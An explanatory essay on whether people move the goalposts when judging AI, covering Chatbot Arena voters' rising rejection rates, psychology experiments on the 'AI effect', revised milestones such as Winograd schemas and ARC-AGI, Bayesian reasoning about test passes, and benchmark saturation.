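The most serious alternative explanation is that people asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. The log doesn't include the text of the requests or answers, but it records each request's language and length, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for features such as creativity or specialist knowledge. LMSYS had one language model assign all the tags by the same criteria, so their meaning didn't change between 2023 and 2024. Adjusting for these features lowered the rise in rejections only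 from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. Rejections also rose in each of the seven most common languages.

But the tags are crude. Someone might ask for a birthday poem in 2023 and, a year later, for one in strict metre whose lines spell out a name. Both requests could get the same tags, although the second is much harder.

Chen and colleagues estimated that, by the usual rule for this calculation, such hidden differences would have to matter 36 times as much as the features in the log to explain the whole rise. But the rule assumes that even complete knowledge of the requests would explain very little of how people vote. If complete knowledge would explain 23% of the variation in votes, about twelve times what the recorded features explain, the hidden differences would need to matter only as much as the recorded ones. Requests that recur often are a better check, but there are so few of them that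 the result is compatible with no rise at all.

A frozen model can also behave differently if its host changes the hidden instructions it receives or the maximum length of its answers. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing whether the length of each model's answers stayed steady, and only eight of the 40 models passed. Rejections rose for pairs of these eight models too, but more slowly. Meta's Llama 3 70B was among those that failed. Its published weights can't have changed, yet its answers grew 5.9% longer each month, even after allowing for the opponent, the length of the request and whether the request was in English. Either people were asking it for different things or the site was running it with different settings.

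LMSYS changed the code of the voting page 56 times in this period. Counting only the trend between changes gives a rise of 1.03 points a month. The share of rejections jumped by about as much, on average, at the eleven biggest changes as on other dates.

Two sudden jumps in rejections are harder to explain by gradually rising standards. When GPT-4o appeared on the site in May 2024, the share of rejections for unchanged pairs rose by about five points. It rose by almost nine points around 7 August, when a new version of ChatGPT appeared and daily traffic went from about 5,800 votes to 7,500. The same people are unlikely to have become that much stricter overnight, but new visitors may have arrived with different requests or standards. Without that last week, the rise is still 1.56 points a month, so the August jump doesn't account for the main result. But it suggests that the share of rejections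 also depends on who is visiting and what they ask.

### Regular voters and newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall over time, and researchers have usually attributed this to a change in who rates it. Early buyers tend to be enthusiasts, and later buyers like the product less. The same could have happened on Arena.

To test this, Chen and colleagues followed individual voters, using an identifier derived from each voter's network address. About 24,500 identifiers appeared over a period of at least a month, and they accounted for 29% of the votes. When votes were compared only with earlier votes from the same identifier, the rate of rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. The rise was 2.30 points a month in the 11,642 votes from the same identifier on the same pair of models, cast more than a month apart. A change in the crowd therefore can't be the whole explanation,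 unless the identifiers are a very unreliable way to follow people.

In the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times rejected both answers 2.56 points more often than those who had voted less. This fits Peter Welinder's reply to the complaints about ChatGPT in 2023, that heavy users notice more faults. But experience on the site explains only part of the trend, since the rate still rises by 1.50 points a month after controlling for the number of earlier votes.

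Later newcomers were also harsher. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair of models. Chen and colleagues think these newcomers were already used to better AI elsewhere.

That is plausible, but many people at a university or company can share one network address, and a regular voter who moves house or switches to a phone can look like a newcomer. If the share of regular voters among the apparent newcomers grew over time, experience would explain some of the apparent newcomers' harshness. People who first tried the site in 2024 may also have differed in other ways from those who first tried it in 2023.

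### Adaptation and the hedonic treadmill

Chen and colleagues explain their results with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in full in 1964. According to this theory, people judge something by comparing it with a reference level that combines their past experiences. If their experiences improve, the reference level rises, and the same thing seems worse than it used to. A hotel room that delighted someone on their first trip abroad can disappoint them after a year of staying in better hotels, even if the room hasn't changed.

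In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell used the term "hedonic treadmill" for what happens when people's standards rise as their lives improve, leaving them about as satisfied as before. In a well-known example that fits this idea, countries have become richer without lasting increases in how happy people say they are.

Across Arena as a whole, models improved between May 2023 and August 2024, but the share of "both are bad" votes stayed about the same, at 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A model from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Four-fifths of the model appearances in August 2024 were by models stronger than any available on the site in May 2023.

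If people rejected a given pair 17.8 percentage points more often in August 2024 than in May 2023, then by their May 2023 standards they would have rejected only about 3% of answers from the August 2024 models. This rough estimate has a margin of error of about five points either way and assumes that the rise was the same for every pair. Still, it illustrates how a large improvement in the models could barely change the rejection rate when standards rise.

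The neat return to the starting point is partly luck. The monthly share of rejections varied between 13.8% and 20.6%, and it was highest in the last month, which included the surge of 7 August. A count that ended in a month with a lower share would have shown some improvement. The treadmill idea doesn't require the two changes to cancel exactly.

Because the site chose the models, Chen and colleagues could check whether people judged more harshly right after seeing a strong one. Voters were no harsher, and in one version of the analysis they were slightly milder. Chen and colleagues say this fits a reference level that builds up slowly, which one more example would hardly change. But the same result would be expected if seeing better models had no effect on people's standards, so it is not much evidence for the theory.

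The average strength of Arena's models rose almost linearly over the period (its correlation with the date was 0.99). Anything else that grew steadily in those months, such as people's familiarity with typical chatbot mistakes, would fit the rise in rejections equally well. Chen and colleagues also did not know which other AI systems each voter had used. Their evidence that people became harder to please is therefore stronger than their evidence that AI progress caused this.

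They use "pickier" both for voters who want more from an answer and for voters who look at answers more closely, because the votes can't distinguish the two. Only the first group has moved the goalposts. A person who starts checking a chatbot's references and finds that half are invented may have wanted correct references all along, in which case their standard hasn't changed.

Arena's voters also chose to compare chatbots, so they may not be typical of the public. The log ends in August 2024, before the first reasoning models and a year before GPT-5, so it can't show whether people's standards kept rising at the same rate. For a better test, Chen and colleagues propose showing people either stronger or weaker AI on similar tasks, then having them all rate the same saved pairs of answers and rate them again later. That would keep the requests fixed as well as the models, and show how long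 any change lasts.

The study suggests that users saying a chatbot has got worse, or being no happier with this year's models than last year's, is weak evidence that the technology has declined or stalled. But Arena users were not voting on the rate of progress. A voter could repeatedly click "both are bad" and still believe, correctly, that AI was improving fast.

### Santoro and Monin's AI effect

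The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in moving goalposts when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, an article from Stanford's business school, that they noticed people often seemed defensive when discussing such milestones and turned to what AI still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin suspected that people might be protecting their sense of being special.

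Their idea came from social identity theory, the view that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. People used to distinguish themselves from animals by pointing to language and reason. If machines can also use language and reason, people might look for other traits that set humans apart.

Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants. For the first, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities people share with AI, such as using language and logic, doing computations, recognising faces and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having beliefs, desires, a personality, a sense of humour and relationships. On average, people rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

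Around 800 other people then took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect.

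Santoro and Monin designed the other experiments to test different explanations. Reading about any non-human thing in human terms might have had the same result, or participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. In the last experiment, Santoro and Monin told participants that AI was improving, without giving them an article to read, and found the same effect. Monin told Simmons that the effect appeared every time the researchers mentioned advances in AI.

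They had expected people to play down the abilities that AI shares with humans, but ratings of those abilities didn't fall. Santoro told Simmons that people still considered logic just as central to human nature, even if machines are now better at it.

If Tesler's account of the AI effect is right, people should value logic and language less after reading that AI is good at them. Santoro and Monin found instead that people put more weight on other things. They also didn't ask what counts as intelligence. After reading about AI, someone could rate love as more essential to being human without considering it a kind of intelligence or changing their mind about whether chess or the bar exam requires intelligence.

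The experiments also don't show people underestimating AI. Under Santoro and Monin's explanation, people emphasise love and personality because they take the advances seriously. Someone who thought the article was hype would have less reason to feel threatened by it.

The participants answered before ChatGPT made language models widely known. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin asked whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by advances in AI. Their list of attributes may also need revising. It classed having a personality as distinctively human, but in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over real people when it played a shy teenager. A machine that seems to have a personality may not really have one, but Santoro and Monin sorted the attributes by what people thought AI could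 do, and that may well have changed.

### Later experiments with conflicting results

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite pattern in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, which reports three experiments with 920 people in China. The researchers asked participants about "agency", meaning abilities such as planning, communication and thought, and about "experience", which includes emotions, desires and personality.

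In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots were still at an early stage, with examples such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated abilities on a seven-point scale. The average rating for agency was 4.65 among those who had read about highly capable robots, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 among those who had read about less capable robots. The difference between the first group and the control group was 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

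The second experiment compared only the two kinds of robot and also asked about experience. Agency averaged 4.85 after the text about capable robots and 5.27 after the other text, while experience averaged about 6.1 or 6.2 in both groups. Xu and colleagues therefore found a fall in the abilities that AI has and no change in the ones it lacks, whereas Santoro and Monin found no change in the abilities that AI has and a rise in the ones it lacks.

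The researchers suggest that their materials explain the difference. Earlier studies asked about things machines have long been able to do, such as doing computations and detecting sounds, and people may never have thought these very important to being human. And because both groups in the second experiment had read about robots, both may already have been rating emotions highly.

The explanation for emotions seems reasonable, especially since an average above 6 out of 7 leaves little room for a rise. The explanation for agency is less convincing, because Santoro and Monin's list of shared abilities also included language, logic and communication.

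The wording of the question may better explain the lower scores. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute was to being human, while the Chinese study used a scale from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". Someone who has just read that robots are good at planning may decide that planning is important for robots and give it a lower number, while still thinking it just as important for people. The lower scores therefore don't clearly show that people had come to see planning as less essential to humans.

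In their third experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether a feeling of threat was the cause. All participants read about advances in robots. Some then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show human-like agency, while others read that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different. The second group felt the boundary between people and machines was clearer, and they rated agency 0.21 points higher for humans. The claim they read is close to the argument that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made about AGI in *Nature*. The small difference suggests that the argument can make people feel better about being human, but that doesn't affect whether it is correct.

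Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) found mixed results in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*. They asked people about minds before and after showing them what language models could do. Afterwards, people rated their own minds more highly but thought the attributes of a mind were less unique to humans. The developmental psychologist pilyoung writes, in a post with the same title, that the study had 133 participants, who read scenarios in which ChatGPT answered difficult questions.

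This is compatible with Santoro and Monin's result, because an attribute can be essential to people without being unique to them. Seeing a machine use an ability is also a sensible reason to consider it less unique. But in a before-and-after survey, some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

*AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines display social and emotional abilities, people see more of a mind in them and then judge real people, such as employees, to be more like machines. PsyPost describes an experiment in which watching an emotional, dancing robot made people see others as less human when the robot's abilities were similar to a person's. When the robot supposedly had superhuman abilities, such as X-ray vision, viewers saw other people as more human. The way a researcher describes a machine can therefore reverse the result, which is another reason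 not to expect one general reaction to AI progress.

These experiments are about what people think about humans, which may influence how they judge machines. None of them asked people to set a standard for AI, showed them that a machine had met it, and then asked whether they still accepted the standard.

*Defending humankind* comes closer to testing how people judge a machine's work. In its four experiments, 1,708 people liked the same artwork less when its label said that AI had made it. They also thought it less creative and felt less awe, and the effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. These people judged AI art more harshly than human art, but their standards weren't necessarily rising, since someone could mark AI art down by the same amount every year. This bias couldn't explain the rise in rejections on Arena, because voters there knew that both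 answers came from AI and didn't know which models had written them.

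## What the cases share, and when raising the bar is justified

Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that people's standards rise, but people may sometimes be right to raise them. To judge a particular case, you need to know what someone said before a machine met their standard, and what they learned from how the machine met it.

Scott Alexander describes another case, involving Winograd schemas, in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a blog post from September 2024. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by knowing something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Alexander recalls that several AI scientists in the 2010s thought a machine would need true understanding to solve these. When one of the GPT models solved them, the scientists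 suggested that its training data had included the known examples. Alexander thinks this might be true, but adds that nobody now claims GPT models can't use pronouns, or that using them is the essence of intellect.

| Milestone | Who set it | Reaction | What replaced it | New demand stated before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating everyone at chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | Good chess means little | No single test | No |
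| Turing test | Turing, 1950 | Little public notice in 2025 | Definitions of AGI | Partly; critics had rejected the test since 1964 |
| Winograd schemas | AI scientists, 2010s | The answers may have been in the training data | Art, poetry, new proofs | Unknown |
| Everyday questions that GPT-3 failed | Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Right answers to known questions prove little | New questions of the same kind | Yes, in a 2019 book, by Marcus's account |
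| Five image prompts | Alexander and Vitor, 2022 | Marcus: the bet is won, but the problem isn't solved | Harder prompts | Yes, by Marcus in 2022 |
| An A in Caplan's exam | Caplan, 2023 | Caplan: I was wrong | Nothing | No new demand |
| A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Altman, 2024 | GPT-5 is a small step | A clear lead over the latest models | No, but people had judged GPT-4 that way |
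| Doing most valuable work better than people | OpenAI, 2018 | Brockman: this is the AGI era | A looser, undefined standard | No |

Only Hofstadter clearly set a milestone, saw a machine reach it, and then decided that it meant little. The Winograd scientists may have done the same, but Alexander doesn't name them. He writes that the history of AI consists of people promising to believe a machine is intelligent once it does some particular thing, and then not believing it. That fairly describes the field as a whole, but in most of these cases the people who were unimpressed had never made such a promise.

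Marcus's record is the easiest to check. In September 2022 he called compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts, his "touchstone" for AI. He traced the argument back 35 years to a critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, and had made it himself in a 2001 book. His objections to later image models may have flaws, but he didn't invent them to avoid admitting defeat.

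Some people did change their minds. On 9 January 2023, as Barnett records, Caplan found ChatGPT "only a little" amazing despite its D. By 3 April, Caplan was calling GPT-4's result on his new exam "Biblical".

Other people have lowered the bar. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. People dropped a requirement because machines kept failing it, which is the AI effect in reverse. A column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *the easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, warned of the temptation to do this deliberately. It said that AGI, defined as the ability to do any intellectual task a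 human can, was at least decades away, and joked that the quickest way to get there might be to redefine the term.

### Reasons to revise a test

Newman's 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox* gives the best general defence of moving the goalposts. He argues that people discover the full extent of some problems only by solving parts of them. A driverless car has to stay in its lane before engineers can learn how it copes with blowing rubbish, and it has to cover many miles before it meets a fire crew. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and one car drove into wet concrete. By the time he wrote, the cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but still weren't ready for general use. The engineers had made astonishing progress and also learned that the job was much bigger than they had thought.

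If general intelligence is a problem of this kind, a sensible person could accept a test in good faith and discover its flaws only when a machine passed it. Revising a standard after a success is therefore not suspicious in itself, since often nobody could have revised it earlier.

Newman applied this to GPT-4's success in the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for college credit. Five years earlier, he wrote, almost anyone would have said that a top mark required substantial reasoning, but now "shallow reasoning" and an enormous store of knowledge appeared to be enough. This is less convincing than the example of the cars. Anyone can see a car stuck in wet concrete, but Newman doesn't cite any test of how GPT-4 found its answers. He seems to have inferred that its reasoning was shallow from other things it couldn't do, such as form long-term memories or revise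 a long piece of work. Those failures are some evidence, but a system could reason well about biology without being able to form long-term memories.

Newman also expected the finish line to keep receding, so that forecasts based on current abilities would always tend to be too optimistic. But at least one prominent forecast has since shortened. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. In October 2026 he said two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He still wanted to see better memory, more reliable reasoning and the ability to keep learning, all of which he had listed in April. His company sells AI, and he has admitted using some of his urgent language to get governments' attention, so his forecast is weak evidence that AGI is near. It does show that someone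 can list missing abilities and still think AGI is getting closer.

A second reason to revise a test is that different methods can produce the same answer. Marcus cites the psychologist John R. Anderson, who argued in the early 1970s that this makes it hard to infer how a mind works from a few of its responses. When people chose chess or exams as tests, only people could pass them, and people have many other abilities as well, but a machine can have the tested ability without the others.

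A third reason is that people often don't need a precise definition until a machine comes close to meeting it. The researcher Irving compares AGI to a region whose borders matter only when you are near it. Someone flying from Tokyo to Switzerland doesn't need to know exactly where the Swiss border runs, but someone walking through the suburbs of Basel does, because they spread into France and Germany.

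Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar point in an essay quoted in *Summits and Goalposts* (2026). She writes that in about 2006, "AGI" was useful for distinguishing a possible future technology from programs that only filtered spam or detected card fraud. Today's best systems meet some definitions of AGI but fall far short of others, so the term no longer makes that distinction clearly.

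*Summits and Goalposts* gives an everyday example of this. A student who had made friends online had always assumed that such friends would meet in person if one of them happened to travel nearby, but only noticed the assumption when a class discussed AI companions. The student already held this condition but had never needed to state it, because until then every possible friend had been able to satisfy it.

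Some people go further and argue that so much disagreement about whether AGI has arrived means it must be close. A good reply, from a commenter on *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, is that if by AGI you mean machines that build Dyson spheres (vast structures for collecting a star's energy), other people's arguments about the word give you no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon. Irving's comparison explains why people start arguing about definitions, but you can't use it to estimate how far away AGI is by your own definition.

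### Revisions in one direction

The case against revision is that people who had accepted a test tend to find fault with it only after a machine passes, and almost always conclude that the machine deserves less credit. If they were simply learning about tests, they should sometimes find these faults before a machine passes, and sometimes decide that a test was too hard and that a machine which failed it had the ability after all. Critics rarely conclude that a machine was underrated in this way, although promoters readily do.

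Alexander predicted one such revision in September 2024, when he wrote that language models had already passed the Turing test or soon would, and that "no one will care", because people would just decide that the test had been wrong. Jones and Bergen reported their result about six months later, and it did attract little attention. But his correct prediction doesn't show that the reaction was biased, because someone who knew how many philosophers had already rejected the test could have predicted the same thing.

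He gave three possible explanations for the pattern and endorsed all of them. It might be unexpectedly easy to imitate intelligence without having it, people's egos might be too fragile to credit a machine with intelligence, and intelligence might always turn out to consist of parts that don't look intelligent. Only the second is a bias. The first is a reason to give less weight to a machine passing a test. The third is a reason not to dismiss a machine just because you understand how it works, as McDermott had argued about Deep Blue.

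Some definitions of intelligence determine whether a machine's passing a test counts before anyone looks at the evidence. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test", a remark quoted in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. He called this definition narrow, but thought it the only starting point for a rigorous discussion. Taken literally, it means that no pass can ever be discounted, while Tesler's saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet means that every pass must be. A useful standard has to leave open whether a pass reflects the machine's intelligence or a flaw in the test.

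*Summits and Goalposts* tries to separate good revisions from bad ones with an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Earlier astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe had also revised their theory, adding circles to the planets' paths to fit awkward observations, but the circles didn't predict anything new. Lakatos called the first kind of change progressive and the second degenerating.

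The essay counts François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles as progressive. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and published puzzles to measure it. When models began to do well on the first set, he and his colleagues released a second, and in March 2026 a third that tests exploration and planning. Each version specifies in advance what a machine must do, so models can prove the designers wrong by doing it, sometimes quickly. The essay reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 on the third set, and within months GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in a comparable set-up.

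Lakatos's rule is a good way to catch excuses, but a critic could follow it and still mislead people. A critic who keeps choosing tasks that current models fail will always have a new test with a low score, even while the range of such tasks shrinks. A fair account would also report how many of the old tests the models now pass.

### Bowman's warning about understatement

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that judging AI too harshly can do harm, even though people sometimes treat it as a harmless or even cautious mistake. He was writing for researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle language. He thought many of them had reacted to hype by describing the best systems as less capable than they were.

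One of his examples is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test in a way that fooled the models of the time but not people. The best of those models scored 81 on the original test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, with about half the errors. Yet researchers were still citing the 2017 study in 2020 as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

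Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer model DeBERTa scored 96%. Someone who read only the papers on BERT would have had a badly outdated idea of what language models could do, even if every result in those papers was correct.

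Bowman thought it would backfire if researchers stressed AI's failures in the hope of discouraging companies from harmful uses. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system doesn't understand language. It may then ignore them when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased against some of the people it affects. Understating what AI can do also makes it harder to persuade anyone to prepare for more capable systems.

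He didn't blame the critics alone. When good benchmark scores are usually followed by disappointment, he wrote, it is rational to treat the next good score with extreme scepticism. His remedy was better tests and a rule for reporting failures. Anyone who describes a failure should make clear:

- what kind of model failed
- whether it is much less capable than the best available
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it

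The last point matters because anyone can produce a score of zero by keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong. Bowman pointed out that you could do the same to a careful human, since even experts sometimes disagree with the majority answer. Marcus and Davis's 2020 set, for example, left out the questions that a version of GPT-3 had answered well, so GPT-3's failures on the rest can't show how often it went wrong overall.

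Bowman deliberately didn't propose the same rule for successes. Developers usually make sure a new model can do what the old one could, so a success is likely to carry over, while a failure may not. That seems right for researchers comparing generations of models, but a newspaper reader would still benefit from knowing whether a company chose a test because its model did well on it.

### How much a pass should change your mind

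Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far new evidence should change an estimate. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system has general ability. You give it a test that 95% of systems with general ability would pass, but only 5% of systems without it. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would have general ability, and 95 of them would pass. Of the other 900, 45 would pass. So 95 of the 140 passes would come from systems with general ability, and a pass should raise your estimate from 10% to 68%:

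P(ability | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

Now suppose researchers discover that narrow programs can often pass by searching or memorising, so 60% of systems without general ability pass. Then 540 of those 900 systems would pass, and only 95 of the 635 passes would come from systems with general ability. A pass would then raise your estimate from 10% to just 15%.

You would still learn a lot from a failure. Only 5 systems with general ability would fail, compared with 360 without it, so a failure lowers your estimate from 10% to 1.4%. Passing a test can therefore be close to necessary for general ability but far from sufficient. A critic who takes failures seriously and is hardly moved by successes may be reasoning correctly.

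But a pass still has to raise the critic's estimate a little. Before the test, your estimate should equal the average of the two estimates you might end up with, weighted by how likely each result is. Here, 63.5% of 15% plus 36.5% of 1.4% is about 10%. A failure can therefore lower your estimate only if a pass would raise it. Someone who has cited a model's mistakes as evidence against it can't then say that correct answers to the same questions aren't evidence for it.

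The discount depends on the 60% figure. If critics choose that figure only because a machine has passed and they don't like the conclusion, they can explain away any result. To justify it, they need evidence about how the machine passed, or about other systems that passed without the ability.

If GPT-4 had seen Caplan's published answers, it could have earned its first A with no grasp of economics, so he gave it an exam that no model could have seen. Using the example's figures, suppose a model without understanding had a 60% chance of passing the old exam and a 5% chance of passing the new one. Passing the old exam would raise the estimated probability that the model understands economics from 10% to 15%, and passing the new one as well would raise it to 77%. Caplan's suspicion was reasonable, and checking it gave him a much better reason to change his mind than the first result had.

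Failures found by searching need a similar correction. If a system with general ability answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 98% chance of getting at least one of 80 questions wrong. Finding a mistake after a long search is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks the ability. The share of questions it gets wrong is much more informative, provided that nobody chose the questions because they were hard for that system.

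The same arithmetic helps explain why Alexander found that each advance looked like a mere trick on its own, but that dismissing many together felt like blameworthy goalpost-moving. Suppose a system passes five tests like the one that 60% of systems without general ability pass. If the results are independent, your estimate of the probability that it has general ability rises from 10% to 53%. A critic who dismisses each pass separately will miss this combined effect.

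The results may not be independent, though. Newman compared the list of tests that AI had passed by 2023 to a tennis player's victories at four major tournaments, which are impressive but don't suggest that the player could win the Tour de France. He thought most of the tests involved short tasks that a qualified person could do in one go, without knowing the background. If the same shortcut works on all five tests, passing them all is little more evidence than passing one. To find out whether AI has many abilities or one widely useful trick, researchers need tests that differ in what they require, such as remembering something for a month or abandoning a plan that isn't working.

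### Judging a particular revision

The arguments on both sides suggest some questions to ask when someone changes a standard:

- Did the same person accept the old standard before the result?
- What evidence shows that the old test was faulty, apart from the unwelcome result?
- Had they treated the opposite result as evidence?
- Does the new standard say what would meet it, and could a person meet it?

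When Marcus responded to the image bet in July 2025, for example, he had never accepted its five prompts as a test. Three years earlier, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, he had written that the real question was whether the general problem persisted, not what a model did with particular strings of words.

His evidence that the old test was faulty is mixed. GPT-4o succeeded with a new prompt he wrote, which makes it less likely that the model had just memorised the public ones. But it failed with more crowded scenes, which is good evidence that five correct pictures don't show mastery.

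Marcus had cited failed pictures as evidence against image models in 2022, so he should have acknowledged when the models improved. He did, calling GPT-4o "markedly better" than DALL-E 2. His new standard is less precise, because he said counterexamples would be much harder to find with real AGI but not how much harder. An artist could draw his three-headed bear, so he wasn't asking for something impossible. He was justified in rejecting the claim that AI had mastered composition, but he had much less support for his further claim that the remaining failures came from limits inherent in language models.

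Brockman's announcement of the AGI era does worse on the same questions. He is president of the company whose charter set the old standard. He called the term fuzzy, which is a fair complaint, but he didn't show that the charter's definition was wrong or that a system could be AGI without meeting it. Astra's weak result on a test of automating work would count against AGI under that definition, and he made the claim anyway. His description of AGI as a "spiritual concept" gave nobody a way to check whether Astra had reached it. He may sincerely believe it has, but he hasn't given anyone else a good reason to change the standard.

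## Measuring progress on a scale that does not move

Researchers often replace a benchmark without changing their minds about what counts as intelligence. The old test may just have stopped being useful for comparing models. But models usually start with low scores on the new one, so someone who follows the headlines may read about scores of 90% one year and 5% the next, even though the models are steadily improving. To measure progress over several years, researchers need to put results from different tests and dates on one scale.

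### Why benchmarks wear out

A common reason for replacing a benchmark is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied it in 60 text benchmarks. They took the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divided it by the random error expected in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap between the models, and an index near 0 means that they really differ. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

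That count depends heavily on how they estimated the error. If the best model gets 93% on MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, and the fifth-best gets 90%, the random error in the gap is only about 0.3 points and the index is practically zero. But Akhtar and colleagues treat each test as if it had only the square root of its number of questions, to stop a few huge tests from dominating the results. MMLU then counts as about 126 questions, the error rises to 3.5 points and the index to 0.48. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though their order from most to least saturated changed much less.

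The index also ignores how high the scores are. Five models scoring close to 30% can get a high index, although Akhtar and colleagues would call that stagnation, and a new kind of model might end it.

The study found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to show whether it helps. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller error. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

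Leaked answers are another problem because a model can repeat them from memory. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that researchers have found leaked test data across widely used ones. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and people checked it.) Developers can also get much of the advantage of a leak by training a model on examples that closely resemble the test.

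Some benchmarks contain faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks models to repair real software and runs automatic checks on the result. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, among the tasks models often failed, many had checks that rejected working repairs. On a test like that, a flawless programmer would score below 100%, and a model could score higher than the programmer by memorising what the checks expect.

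The hardest fault to repair is weak construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure the ability it is named for. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a disputed definition of what they were measuring, or none at all, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. "Mathematical ability" could mean getting right answers in engineering software or solving problems the way people do, and a single score can't measure both.

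These faults have different consequences for old results. If a sound test saturates, models have learned the task, and a harder test doesn't change that. If the answers leaked, some of the old scores were too high. If the test never measured the ability it was named for, people were wrong to be impressed by the scores.

### The life of MMLU

Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25%. GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and OpenAI's o3 reached 93%, according to Epoch AI. o3 scored only seven points higher than GPT-4 but gave half as many wrong answers.

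A model's remaining mistakes are hard to interpret. On a test of 16,000 questions, a one-point lead is too large to be luck. But if the answer key is wrong on one question in fifty, a model could gain that point by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

By 2024 researchers had published MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with different questions that offered more answer options and required more reasoning. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six models on both tests. A one-point gap between models on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, so someone who switched tests and kept counting points could think that progress had sped up.

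The difference disappeared when Costa used log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. This scale stretches out differences near the ceiling, where a gain from 98% to 99% halves the errors. A gain of one unit on MMLU then went with a gain of 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro. But with only six models, the margin of error runs from 0.79 to 1.16, too wide to be sure. MMLU-Pro also requires somewhat different abilities, so no conversion can make the two tests the same.

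### ARC-AGI and its successors

François Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize have replaced their puzzles twice. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format but has harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so the player has to explore, learn how each game works, guess its goal and plan how to reach it.

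ARC-AGI no longer belongs among the tests that Akhtar and colleagues listed as unsaturated despite long exposure. By July 2026 ARC Prize had verified scores of about 98% on the first version. On the second, the best score has risen from GPT-5's 10% to 96%.

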